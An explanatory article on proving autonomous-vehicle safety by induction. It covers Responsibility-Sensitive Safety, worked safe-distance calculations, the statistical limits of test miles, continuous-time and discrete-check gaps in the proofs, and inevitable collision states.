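# Using induction to verify autonomous-vehicle safety without checking all future outcomes

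## Why checking every future fails, and what induction does instead

An autonomous vehicle is a car that steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Many times a second, its sensors detect the surroundings, planning software selects the next movement, and a controller carries it out. Verifying the car's safety means giving good reasons, ideally before the public rides in it, to believe that the planning software will not cause a collision. Engineers can drive the car a very long way and count the crashes, or try to work out in advance everything that might happen, but the number of miles or possible outcomes is enormous.

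Some engineers have therefore turned to mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and then showing that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. In driving, the proof has to show that the car starts in a safe state and that every action open to it leads to another safe state, so nobody has to list the possible futures. The best-known scheme of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published in 2017 and revised in 2018. In this field, the "ego vehicle" is the car whose safety the proof is meant to establish.

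### How fast the futures multiply

The original RSS paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), supposes that a car can choose among ten accelerations along the road and ten across it. This gives 100 possible actions at each step and 100ᵀ possible sequences over T steps. The paper's planner makes a decision every tenth of a second, so one second of driving has 10²⁰ possible sequences and ten seconds have 10²⁰⁰.

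The other figure is the number of possible situations. The planner needs six numbers to describe one other car: its position, velocity and acceleration, each measured both along and across the road. If each number can take only ten values, which is a very crude grid, one car can be in any of 10⁶ conditions, and k cars can be in any of 10⁶ᵏ. A table with a row for every situation would need 10¹⁸ rows for three nearby cars and 10⁶⁰ rows for ten.

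Both figures come from the part of the paper about choosing a good action, where "good" includes comfort and getting to the right exit. But checking safety by enumeration would take at least as much computation, and probably much more, since 100ᵀ covers only the ego vehicle's choices and other drivers have choices too. The check also can't stop after a few seconds because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, an action that looks harmless now may start a chain of events that ends in a crash ten minutes later.

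### What test miles can establish

Test-driving alone cannot make up for the inability to enumerate every future, according to Kalra and Paddock (2016) in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. They found that a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its reliability on deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

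The RSS paper raises the same objection with a stricter target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from a rate of one death per million hours of human driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one death per 10⁹ hours. They take the data needed to be proportional to the inverse of that rate, which gives about 10⁹ hours, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles an hour. The factor of a thousand is their judgement of what the public would accept, modelled on airbags and aviation standards.

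Even a test of that length can mislead, and Lemma 1 of the paper puts a number on how often. Suppose a system fails in any given hour with probability p, where p is below 0.1, and suppose the hours are independent of each other. Test it for m = 1/p hours, long enough to expect one failure on average. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ᵐ. For small x, 1 − x is at least e⁻²ˣ, so

(1 − p)ᵐ ≥ e⁻²ᵖᵐ = e⁻² ≈ 0.135,

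because pm = 1. The faulty system thus has at least a 13.5% chance of a spotless record, and a tester who sees a spotless record cannot tell it from a system that never fails. The bound is loose, by the way. For small p the true chance is close to 1/e, or 37%. So if the target is one death per 10⁹ hours and a car is in fact ten times too dangerous, 10⁸ hours of testing (three billion miles) will turn up no death at all more than a third of the time.

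A further difficulty, which may matter more in practice, is that changing even one line of the software produces a new system from the tester's point of view, so the count of miles ought to start again from zero.

The lemma covers only a test of length 1/p. In a test three times as long, the chance of recording no events drops to about 5%. A longer test is no help when 1/p is already thirty billion miles, but that is because the event is so rare. For more common events, such as crashes with injuries, statistical testing needs far fewer miles. The lemma also doesn't show what should replace road testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues infer from it that a formal model of safety is the only feasible tool, but that conclusion requires a separate argument against simulation. They argue briefly that validating a simulator of human drivers would be harder than building a safe car.

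The evidence from the road has changed a great deal since 2017. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. That is roughly 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

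An outside analysis also found fewer crashes, though the gap was smaller on the broadest measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by hand and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company disclosed its driverless mileage. IIHS's president said that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

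So driving data can provide useful evidence about safety. In comparisons of injury crashes on city streets, autonomous vehicles have done much better than human drivers.

Waymo does not report a separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety specialist Phil Koopman estimated that the company might need 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. Waymo was then giving a little over 50,000 paid rides a week. It now gives more than 500,000, which would shorten the estimate to about two years. Driving the thirty billion miles needed for the RSS paper's thousandfold target would take more than 140 years at four million miles a week, the rate Waymo gave in an earlier update.

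Small counts also make results easier to dispute. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objected that a single incident made up a third of the statistical case. With only about three serious crashes on record, one more or one fewer changes the rate by about a third. The comparison group matters too, since Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers in an area, including drunk and distracted ones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a different concern from Koopman, that dashboards of aggregate figures can work as publicity and play down unusual cases.

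Later evidence supports the point about software changes fairly well. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since splitting them would weaken the statistics, and uses a separate internal process to approve each new release. In 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour near school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator acted because most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had fully installed the update meant to stop them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A pooled crash rate, however low, could not have shown whether that update worked.

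### A car and a wall

Induction needs only a rule that the car obeys at every step and a proof about one step. It does not require a record of past miles or a list of possible futures. A toy example illustrates each part of the method.

In a simple example, a car drives along a row of cells toward a wall at the end. Its *state*, everything needed to describe it at a given moment, consists of two whole numbers: d, the number of free cells between the car and the wall, and v, its speed in cells per step. At each step the car takes an *action*, which raises its speed by one, keeps it the same, or lowers it by one (never below zero). The car then moves forward at the new speed, and it crashes if that speed is greater than d.

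The obvious rule, which permits any action that does not hit the wall on the current step, does not keep the car from crashing. The rule is meant to maintain the property "the car has not yet crashed", or d ≥ 0. Suppose the car has 4 free cells ahead and a speed of 3. The rule lets it accelerate to 4, since it then moves 4 cells and ends the step just short of the wall, with d = 0. The property still holds, but no available action can preserve it on the next step, because even the hardest braking only reduces the speed to 3 and the car has no free cells left.

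A better property takes account of what the car can still do. From speed v, a car that brakes as hard as it can moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2 cells. So let the property be "the car is able to stop in the remaining space":

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The rule permits an action only if this inequality still holds afterwards. If the new speed is w, the car will have d − w cells left and will need w(w − 1)/2 of them to stop, so the rule permits w exactly when d ≥ w(w + 1)/2.

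The proof has two parts. The *base case* is that the property holds at the start, which is true because a parked car with 10 free cells needs none of them to stop. The *inductive step* is that if the property holds now, the car has a permitted action, and every permitted action makes the property hold again one step later. The second claim is true because the rule permits only actions that preserve the property. The first is true because a moving car can always brake. Braking reduces its speed to v − 1, for which the rule requires d ≥ (v − 1)v/2, and the proof has already assumed this. A car at rest can stay at rest. The property therefore holds at every step, and since v(v − 1)/2 is never negative, the car never hits the wall.

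A property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves is an *invariant*. Here is the car under the rule when it always picks the highest speed it may:

| Step | Free cells before | Speed before | New speed | Free cells after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
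| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules diverge at step 4, where the weak rule lets the car accelerate to a speed of 4 and the strong rule makes it brake.

The stronger property is easier to prove than "never crashes". Although this car never crashes, induction cannot prove it from that statement alone, because knowing that the car has not crashed yet is not enough to show that it will avoid a crash at the next step. The stronger property, that the car can still stop before the wall under full braking, supplies the missing information. It is also no stricter than necessary, since the rule forbids only actions that would make a crash unavoidable. Checking the rule takes little computation. Over 100 steps the car has up to 3¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, while the rule compares two numbers for each of three actions at each step.

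The main difference between real traffic and the wall is that the obstacles move and have drivers, so no rule can prevent every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway. If a neighbouring car swerves into it, it can do nothing, and the only way to rule out such positions is not to drive. RSS therefore has a narrower goal, that the ego vehicle is never responsible for causing a collision. (Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, so they measure something different.) In place of "able to stop", it uses the *safe state*, from which a fixed *emergency manoeuvre*, usually hard braking in lane, avoids any collision for which the ego vehicle would be responsible, whatever other road users do within stated limits. Those limits are the *behavioural assumptions*, such as a bound on how hard the car in front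 can brake.

The central theorem of the 2017 paper has the same structure as the wall proof. The ego vehicle begins in a safe state. At each step it takes only actions that lead to another safe state, whatever other road users do within the assumptions. If it has no such action, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre. It is therefore never responsible for a collision. The theorem still applies if the planner that proposes the actions changes from week to week or is a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as each action is still checked.

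The theorem cannot prove its own premises. The toy proof assumes that the brakes always work. If the car hits a patch of ice at step 4 and stays at speed 3 instead of slowing to 2, it has only one free cell left. Full braking on the next step still moves it two cells forward, so it hits the wall even though the proof contains no mistake. A misjudged distance, or a driver ahead who brakes harder than the assumptions allow, can also cause a crash. Every theorem about driving in the following sections is a *conditional guarantee* of this kind: if the assumptions hold, then safety holds at all times.

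## One car following another

Replacing the wall with a second car turns the toy example into the simplest case in RSS. Two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane, with the ego vehicle behind and no room to swerve. The front car may brake at any moment. It keeps moving for a while after it starts to brake, which gives the ego vehicle more room to stop, but the ego vehicle also covers some distance before it reacts.

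### How long the gap must be

The calculation needs the two speeds and four fixed numbers:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car (the ego vehicle) and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the ego vehicle starts to brake.
- a is the ego vehicle's greatest acceleration during that delay.
- b is the least braking that the ego vehicle guarantees after the delay.
- B is the hardest braking that the ego vehicle expects from the front car.

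In this section's example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), a mathematical introduction to the rules, quotes the three accelerations as sample values from a calibration study of recorded driving. That study used them with a shorter response time of 0.3 s.

A gap is safe if the ego vehicle avoids a collision even when both cars do the worst that the assumptions allow. In the worst case, the front car brakes at B until it stops, while the ego vehicle accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b. This puts the front car as far back as possible and the ego vehicle as far forward as possible at every moment. Any other permitted behaviour leaves at least as large a gap, so only this case needs to be checked.

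During the response time the ego vehicle travels v_r ρ + aρ²/2, which is 10.25 m in the example, and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa, or 21 m/s. A car that slows at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the ego vehicle travels another 21²/8 = 55.125 m. The front car stops after v_f²/(2B) = 25 m. The ego vehicle covers 65.375 m in all and the front car 25 m, so the gap at the start has to make up the difference. This is the safe distance of the 2018 paper:

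d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)) = 40.375 m.

At 20 m/s that is a gap of about two seconds. Here is the worst case, starting from exactly that gap:

| Time (s) | Ego vehicle's speed (m/s) | Front car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40.375 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 16 | 39.125 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 8 | 32.125 |
| 2.5 | 13 | 0 | 21.125 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 6.125 |
| 5.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

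If the gap is exactly d_min, the bumpers can touch just as the ego vehicle stops. Hasuo requires the gap to be strictly greater than d_min to rule out even this contact.

The cars might collide while both are still moving, so comparing their stopping points doesn't quite prove safety. Hasuo covers this possibility by considering which car is faster. If the ego vehicle is faster throughout, the gap shrinks until that vehicle stops. If it starts slower and becomes faster, the gap grows and then shrinks. If it is slower throughout, the gap only grows. In each case the gap is smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle stops, so checking those two moments is enough.

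No other pattern is possible as long as b is less than B, because the front car then loses speed more quickly. Once the ego vehicle is the faster car, it stays faster until it stops. Without that condition, the formula can give a gap that is too small. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, with no delay, and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. Their stopping distances are 56.25 m and 50 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 m. But the ego vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to slow to the front car's speed, and it would close 12.5 m in that time. Starting from a gap of 7 m, it would hit the front car in less than a second.

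The "max(0, …)" in the formula covers the case where the front car is pulling away quickly. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at more than about 32.3 m/s, the front car's stopping distance exceeds the ego vehicle's 65.375 m, so any gap is safe.

Most of the 40 metres comes from the assumed difference in braking. If both cars started braking at the same time from 20 m/s, the ego vehicle would need 50 m to stop and the front car 25 m, a difference of 25 m. The response time adds the other 15.375 m. Shortening it to the calibration study's 0.3 s reduces the safe distance to about 34.1 m.

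In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a single braking value for both cars. With a value of 8 m/s², their original formula gives a safe distance of only about 13 m in the example. In the 2018 revision, the ego vehicle can brake more gently than the car it follows, which triples that distance.

### The 2017 proof

The October 2017 version divides time into steps. At each step, the ego vehicle may choose any acceleration that would leave at least the safe distance at the next step, even if the front car braked as hard as it could. If no acceleration would do so, the ego vehicle must brake as hard as it can.

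Lemma 3 of the paper proves by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. The base case is that the gap is safe at the start. At each later step, if some acceleration keeps the gap safe, the ego vehicle chooses one and the induction continues. If none does, the ego vehicle brakes fully. At the last step when it was not braking fully, it chose an acceleration that left a safe gap one step later. It has braked fully since then, so by the definition of the safe distance it does not collide.

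The test is easy to carry out. Here it is for the example, with steps of a tenth of a second and the 2018 safe distance in place of the 2017 one:

| Ego vehicle's choice | Its speed after 0.1 s (m/s) | Safe distance after 0.1 s (m) | Smallest gap now that permits the choice (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.2 | 43.49 | 43.54 |
| Hold speed | 20.0 | 42.335 | 42.375 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 19.6 | 40.055 | 40.075 |

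With a gap of 43 m, the ego vehicle may hold its speed or brake but must not accelerate. The test covers only the front car's hardest braking because gentler braking always leaves more room.

Braking at 4 m/s² passes the test from any gap above 40.075 m, which includes every gap that is safe now. So the ego vehicle always has a permitted action, just as the car in the wall example could always brake. The rule's last clause covers the case where no acceleration passes the test, and two cars alone in a lane never reach it as long as the assumptions hold. That clause matters when something else removes the margin, such as a third car moving into the gap.

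### The 2018 proof

The 2018 version lets the gap become unsafe and limits what the cars may do until it is safe again. While the gap is safe, the ego vehicle doesn't have to look a step ahead. A gap below the safe distance creates a *dangerous situation*. (In general RSS also requires the cars to be too close sideways, but two cars in one lane always are.)

From that moment, both cars must make a *proper response*. The ego vehicle may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *B*. The ego vehicle assumes this limit when it calculates its safe distance, but the front car is also required to obey it, and a driver who exceeds it is responsible for any resulting crash.

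The induction runs over a list of increasing times, t₁, t₂, t₃, … Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the gap is safe at each time and that no collision happens between consecutive times. The list begins when one of the cars first starts to drive, since the rules forbid it from setting off into a dangerous situation.

For the inductive step, suppose the gap is safe at tᵢ. If it stays safe forever, the cars never collide, because a dangerous situation must precede any collision. Otherwise, let t_b be the moment when the gap becomes dangerous. Both cars then carry out their proper response, and the definition of the safe distance guarantees that they don't collide while doing so. Either the gap becomes safe again, and that moment is the next time on the list, tᵢ₊₁, or the ego vehicle stops behind the front car.

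The proof works because the ego vehicle still has enough room to stop when the gap first becomes dangerous. With both cars at 20 m/s, the situation is dangerous whenever the gap is below 40.375 m, but an ego vehicle that is already braking needs only 25 m. The other 15.375 m allows for the response time. In the worst case, all of it is used. After half a second, the gap is 39.125 m, exactly what the ego vehicle needs to stop from 21 m/s behind a front car braking from 16 m/s. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses a similar comparison of stopping points as the invariant in its computer-checked version of the proof.

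A planner that follows the 2017 rule has to predict the next state for each acceleration it considers. Under the 2018 rule, a planner may accelerate freely while the gap is safe, but it has to detect danger and start braking within the response time.

### Why braking restores the margin

In the 2018 proof, the gap can become safe again because braking reduces the safe distance faster than the gap shrinks. The following calculation derives this from the formula and is not a published result.

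Let d be the actual gap and let h = d − d_min be the margin, which is negative in a dangerous situation. Suppose that d_min is positive, that the ego vehicle is braking at b and that the front car is braking at some rate B'. Then four things happen at once:

- The gap changes at the rate v_f − v_r.
- The term v_r ρ falls at the rate bρ.
- The ego vehicle's braking distance, (v_r + ρa)²/(2b), falls at the rate v_r + ρa.
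- The front car's stopping distance, v_f²/(2B), also falls, which raises d_min at the rate v_f B'/B.

Putting these together gives the rate of change of the margin:

(v_f − v_r) + bρ + (v_r + ρa) − v_f B'/B = (a + b)ρ + v_f(1 − B'/B).

The ego vehicle's speed cancels out of the margin's rate of change. In the example, (a + b)ρ is 3 m/s, and the other term cannot be negative if the front car brakes no harder than B, so the margin grows by at least 3 metres every second. If the front car brakes harder than B, the margin can shrink. For example, it shrinks at 2 m/s when the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 10 m/s². When d_min is zero, the front car is faster and the gap itself is growing.

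How soon the gap is safe again depends on what the front car does. Suppose the gap starts at exactly 40.375 m and the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole response time. If the front car stays at 20 m/s, the margin falls to −6.125 m. Once the ego vehicle brakes, the margin recovers at 23 m/s, and the gap is safe again in about 0.27 seconds.

If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start, the margin falls to −16.125 m and then recovers at 3 m/s. Full recovery would take 5.375 seconds, but the ego vehicle stops after 5.25 seconds, with the margin still 0.375 m short. It stays stopped until the front car moves off. The inductive step therefore has to allow for a full stop as well as for the gap becoming safe again while the ego vehicle is moving.

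### Whether the list of times covers the whole future

The 2018 induction proves that no collision happens before any time on its list, such as t₅ or t₅₀₀. This alone does not prove that no collision ever happens, because an infinite list of increasing times can stay below a finite limit. *Preliminary investigations on induction over real numbers* (Dowek, 2023) gives an example in which successive steps extend a property to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, but never to 1. If the times in a driving proof, measured in seconds, followed this pattern, the proof would not rule out a crash at one second or later.

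This is called Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must always cover half of the remaining distance first. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set* (2026) gives the usual definition, infinitely many events in a finite time. It also notes that real physical systems do not behave this way, which means the problem comes from the mathematical model.

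A safety proof can be incomplete if the model allows infinitely many events in a finite time. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) gives the example of a bouncing ball, modeled with each bounce as a separate event. The bounces get shorter and shorter, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. A proof that follows the ball through any finite number of bounces doesn't cover the states after that time.

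The two-car rules do not exclude a rear car whose accelerator flutters faster and faster, so that the gap repeatedly dips below the safe distance and recovers, at times that converge on one second. Each dip is shorter than the response time, and each new dip starts a new response time, so the car never has to brake. No real pedal or computer could do this, so the example shows a missing step in the proof rather than a danger on the road.

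A form of induction designed for continuous time can fill in the missing step. *The Instructor's Guide to Real Induction* (Clark, 2012) states it with three conditions. The property must be true at the start. If it is true at some moment, it must stay true for at least a short time afterwards. If it is true at every moment before some time, it must also be true at that time.

Ordinary induction has no counterpart to the last condition, and neither does the list of times in the 2018 proof. But the two-car model satisfies it because positions and speeds change without jumps, and so does the margin. If the margin is zero or more at each time on the list, it is also zero or more at the moment to which those times converge, and the induction can start again from there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite Clark's guide in the 2018 paper, but for a different proof, which uses induction over the distance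 between road users who may be hidden from each other.

A simpler way is to do without the list and reason backwards from a supposed collision:

1. Suppose the ego vehicle hits the front car at some time T. Just before T it must have been the faster car. The safe distance is always positive when the ego vehicle is faster, so the gap was dangerous.
2. Go back from T to the last moment at which the gap was still safe. There is such a moment, because the gap was safe at the start and the margin changes without jumps.
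3. The gap was dangerous all the way from that moment to T. So the ego vehicle had one response time and then braked at b or harder, while the front car braked no harder than B.
4. This is the situation for which d_min was calculated, and in that situation the ego vehicle stops in time. So there was no collision at T.

The argument needs only the last time the gap became dangerous. The 2018 paper calls this moment, the start of an unbroken dangerous period, the "Danger Threshold time" and uses it to determine when a proper response begins. The 2017 proof similarly uses the last step without full braking. That step clearly exists because only finitely many steps have passed.

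Dowek compares the same two styles of proof on an equation for a moving point that must not cross a line. He finds reasoning forward from each moment to the next more intuitive, but his version requires the point to be moving away from the line whenever it touches the line. The argument from the last crossing works even if the point's speed away from the line is zero. The two-car margin can also have a zero rate of change, because once the ego vehicle has stopped, the margin changes at v_f(1 − B'/B), which is zero if the front car is braking at exactly B or has also stopped.

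Hasuo also avoids a list of times, by considering one arbitrary moment. His theorem requires that, at each moment, either the gap is safe or the ego vehicle is carrying out a proper response that it began from a safe gap. Neither case allows a collision at that moment, and since the moment was arbitrary, no collision happens at all. Because the response has to begin while the gap is still safe, the controller must act just before the gap becomes dangerous, whereas in the 2018 paper the response time starts when the gap becomes dangerous.

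### What happens between two checks

These arguments treat time as continuous, but a computer checks the gap only at intervals, and the margin can change a lot even in the tenth of a second between two of the planner's decisions.

Suppose the gap in the example is exactly 40.375 m when the computer checks it. The gap is safe, so the 2018 rule allows the ego vehicle to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at the same moment, then by the next check, a tenth of a second later, the gap has shrunk by only 5 cm, but the safe distance has grown to 43.49 m because the ego vehicle is now faster and the front car slower. The gap is then about 3.2 m too short.

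A series of checks can also miss a collision if it records only the gap. Suppose the ego vehicle is 1 m behind the front car, is moving 5 m/s faster, and brakes 10 m/s² harder. The formula for the gap gives −0.25 m after half a second and 1 m again after one second, so the cars collide between two readings that both show a 1 m gap. With readings every tenth of a second, the same difference in braking can hide an overlap of at most 1.25 cm.

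A response time ρ longer than the interval between checks solves both problems. The safe distance already allows for anything the ego vehicle may do during the response time, so no collision can happen before the next check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state this condition on ρ in one of their 2017 proofs. When they check a whole manoeuvre at separate instants, they also increase ρ slightly to compensate for the time between checks.

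The delay before a check uses up part of the response time. If the gap becomes dangerous just after one check, the computer detects this almost a tenth of a second later, which leaves 0.4 s of the 0.5 s for the software to react and the brakes to take hold. If the software and brakes need the full 0.5 s, the correct value of ρ is 0.6 s and the safe distance rises from 40.375 m to 43.54 m. This is exactly the gap that the 2017 rule requires before the ego vehicle may accelerate, because looking one step ahead in the worst case is equivalent to adding one step to the response time.

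## Many vehicles at once

On an ordinary road, the ego vehicle has cars in front and behind, and often on either side. The two-car proof extends to all of them only if the ego vehicle can make the responses required for each car at the same time. The computer also has to confirm this within a tenth of a second. Both versions of RSS do so by considering each neighbour separately, but they justify this differently.

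### The full-road theorem

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based the proof for a road with many vehicles on three definitions. The first is the emergency manoeuvre (braking hard and straightening out in the lane), which they call the default emergency policy. The second is the safe state, from which this manoeuvre avoids any collision that would be the car's responsibility, whatever others do within the assumptions. The third is the cautious command. A command sets the car's acceleration along and across the road for the next step, and it is *cautious* if it is certain to lead to a safe state.

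The paper's central theorem (Theorem 1) is that a car is never responsible for a collision if it starts in a safe state, gives a cautious command whenever it has one, and otherwise carries out the emergency manoeuvre.

The published proof takes two lines and leaves one useful step implicit. As long as the assumptions hold, the car always has a cautious command, because the emergency manoeuvre itself provides one:

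1. Suppose the car is in a safe state s and carries out the first step of the emergency manoeuvre. The other road users do something within the assumptions, and the result is a new state s′.
2. Suppose s′ is not safe. Then the others could go on to move, still within the assumptions, in a way that makes the car responsible for a collision even though it continues the manoeuvre.
3. Join the two pieces of driving together. Starting from s, the others have moved within the assumptions throughout, the car has carried out the emergency manoeuvre throughout, and it is responsible for a collision. But s is safe, so this cannot happen.
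4. So s′ is safe after all, whatever the others did in the first step. The first step of the manoeuvre is therefore a cautious command.

The induction has the same form as for the car and the wall. The starting state is safe. If the state at one step is safe, the car has a cautious command, and any cautious command makes the next state safe too. Every state is therefore safe, and since a safe state cannot contain a collision for which the car is responsible, no such collision ever happens. The theorem's "otherwise" clause applies only after an assumption has failed, for example when the car in front has braked harder than the limit. The car may then have no cautious command left, so it brakes, which is the best it can do.

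Joining the pieces in step 3 works only if continuing the manoeuvre is the same as starting it again, which isn't true when the ego vehicle has a response time. Suppose the two cars from the previous section are both travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of exactly 40.375 m. For 0.1 s, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle, still in its response time, accelerates at 2 m/s². The gap is now 40.325 m. If a new half-second response time started at this point, the ego vehicle would need 43.49 m and the state would seem unsafe. But only 0.4 s of the response time remain, so the ego vehicle needs exactly 40.325 m. The state therefore has to include how much of the response time has passed.

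It also has to include some history, because two situations with the same positions and speeds can differ in whether they are safe, depending on who created the short gap. If another driver cuts in too closely and the ego vehicle brakes fully but still hits the other car, the rules hold the driver who cut in responsible.

The theorem also limits how much of a plan the computer has to check. Mobileye's planner produces a trajectory that may last ten seconds, but it makes a new decision every tenth of a second, so only the first tenth of a second has to be cautious. If the rest of the plan turns out to be bad, the car can drop it at the next decision, when a cautious command will still be available.

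### Checking one vehicle at a time

The definition of a safe state covers every combination of actions the other road users might take. Ten nearby vehicles can produce a great many combinations, but the computer can ignore nearly all of them because the emergency manoeuvre fixes the ego vehicle's path in advance, so whether a particular car can get in the way depends on that car alone.

To put this precisely, let Uᵢ be the set of states from which vehicle i, moving within its own limits, can bring about a collision for which the ego vehicle is responsible during the manoeuvre. With n other vehicles, the unsafe states are

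U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ,

where ∪ means that a state belongs to at least one of the sets. If vehicle 3 can bring about such a collision by itself, the state is unsafe, whatever the other vehicles do. Conversely, if some combination of movements leads to such a collision, the ego vehicle collides with a particular vehicle. Suppose it is vehicle 3. Its own movements were enough to put it in the ego vehicle's path, so the state belongs to U₃.

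The computer therefore runs n separate checks and rejects a command if any of them fails. It never has to predict what vehicle 3 might do if vehicle 7 swerved.

This depends on fixing the manoeuvre before the checks begin. Suppose the ego vehicle could instead choose its escape. It is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two obstacles block the road ahead, too close for it to stop. A fallen ladder lies across the middle and right lanes, and a little further on, a crashed van covers the left and middle lanes.

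| Escape | Ladder | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | Misses | Hits |
| Move right | Hits | Misses |
| Brake in lane | Hits | Hits |

Checking the ladder alone finds an escape, and so does checking the van alone. But each row of the table contains a hit, so no single escape avoids both. The van is so close to the ladder that the car has no room to go around one and then the other. A computer that only checked whether each obstacle was avoidable on its own would approve a state in which a crash was certain.

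Robotics researchers have studied this problem in general form. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, introduced the name for a state from which the robot eventually hits something no matter which trajectory it follows. For its own safety, a robot should never enter one. They also established the properties that characterise such states, and Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2008), in *An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker*, restate them as formulas. The main one is

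inevitable collision states = ⋂ over manoeuvres of ( ⋃ over objects of the states in which this manoeuvre hits this object ).

The sign ⋂ means that a state belongs to all of the sets. In words, a collision is inevitable if every manoeuvre hits at least one object. The faulty check in the ladder and van example applies the two operations in the wrong order, so it requires a single object that every manoeuvre hits. That condition is harder to meet, so the check misses some dangerous states.

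With the correct order, a computer cannot work out inevitable collision states separately for each obstacle and then combine them, so it has to start again when a new object appears. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) point out this drawback in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* and modify the calculation so that it can take in objects one after another.

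### The price of a fixed escape

A real vehicle has infinitely many possible manoeuvres, so no computer can try them all. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard show that a computer that tries only some of them may miss an escape and reject a safe state, but will never accept a state in which a collision is inevitable. This also justifies the emergency manoeuvre in RSS. With only one manoeuvre, the formula no longer needs an intersection, and the remaining union over objects is the set of separate checks described above.

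The comparison isn't exact. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard count every collision and use a predicted path for each moving object. RSS counts only collisions for which the ego vehicle is responsible, and it allows each road user a range of behaviour.

Checking a list of several manoeuvres takes fairly little computation. For 10 objects and 14 manoeuvres, a computer can make 140 separate checks and then look for a manoeuvre that passes all ten of its checks. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard do this with a graphics card. Their list contains several ways of braking and, for each moving object, a manoeuvre in which the robot matches that object's velocity. They assign each manoeuvre a colour and, for each object, paint the positions from which the manoeuvre would end in a collision with it. Painting the same colour twice changes nothing, so each colour covers all the positions from which its manoeuvre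 would hit at least one object. Different colours combine into darker ones, and a point turns black only if every manoeuvre on the list fails there.

RSS could include swerving in its proof. The induction would still work if the car kept to whichever manoeuvre had passed all the checks, for the same reason it works now when the car keeps braking. Using a single manoeuvre, as the 2017 paper does, makes the proof simpler and the check quicker, but it rules out some states from which the car could escape.

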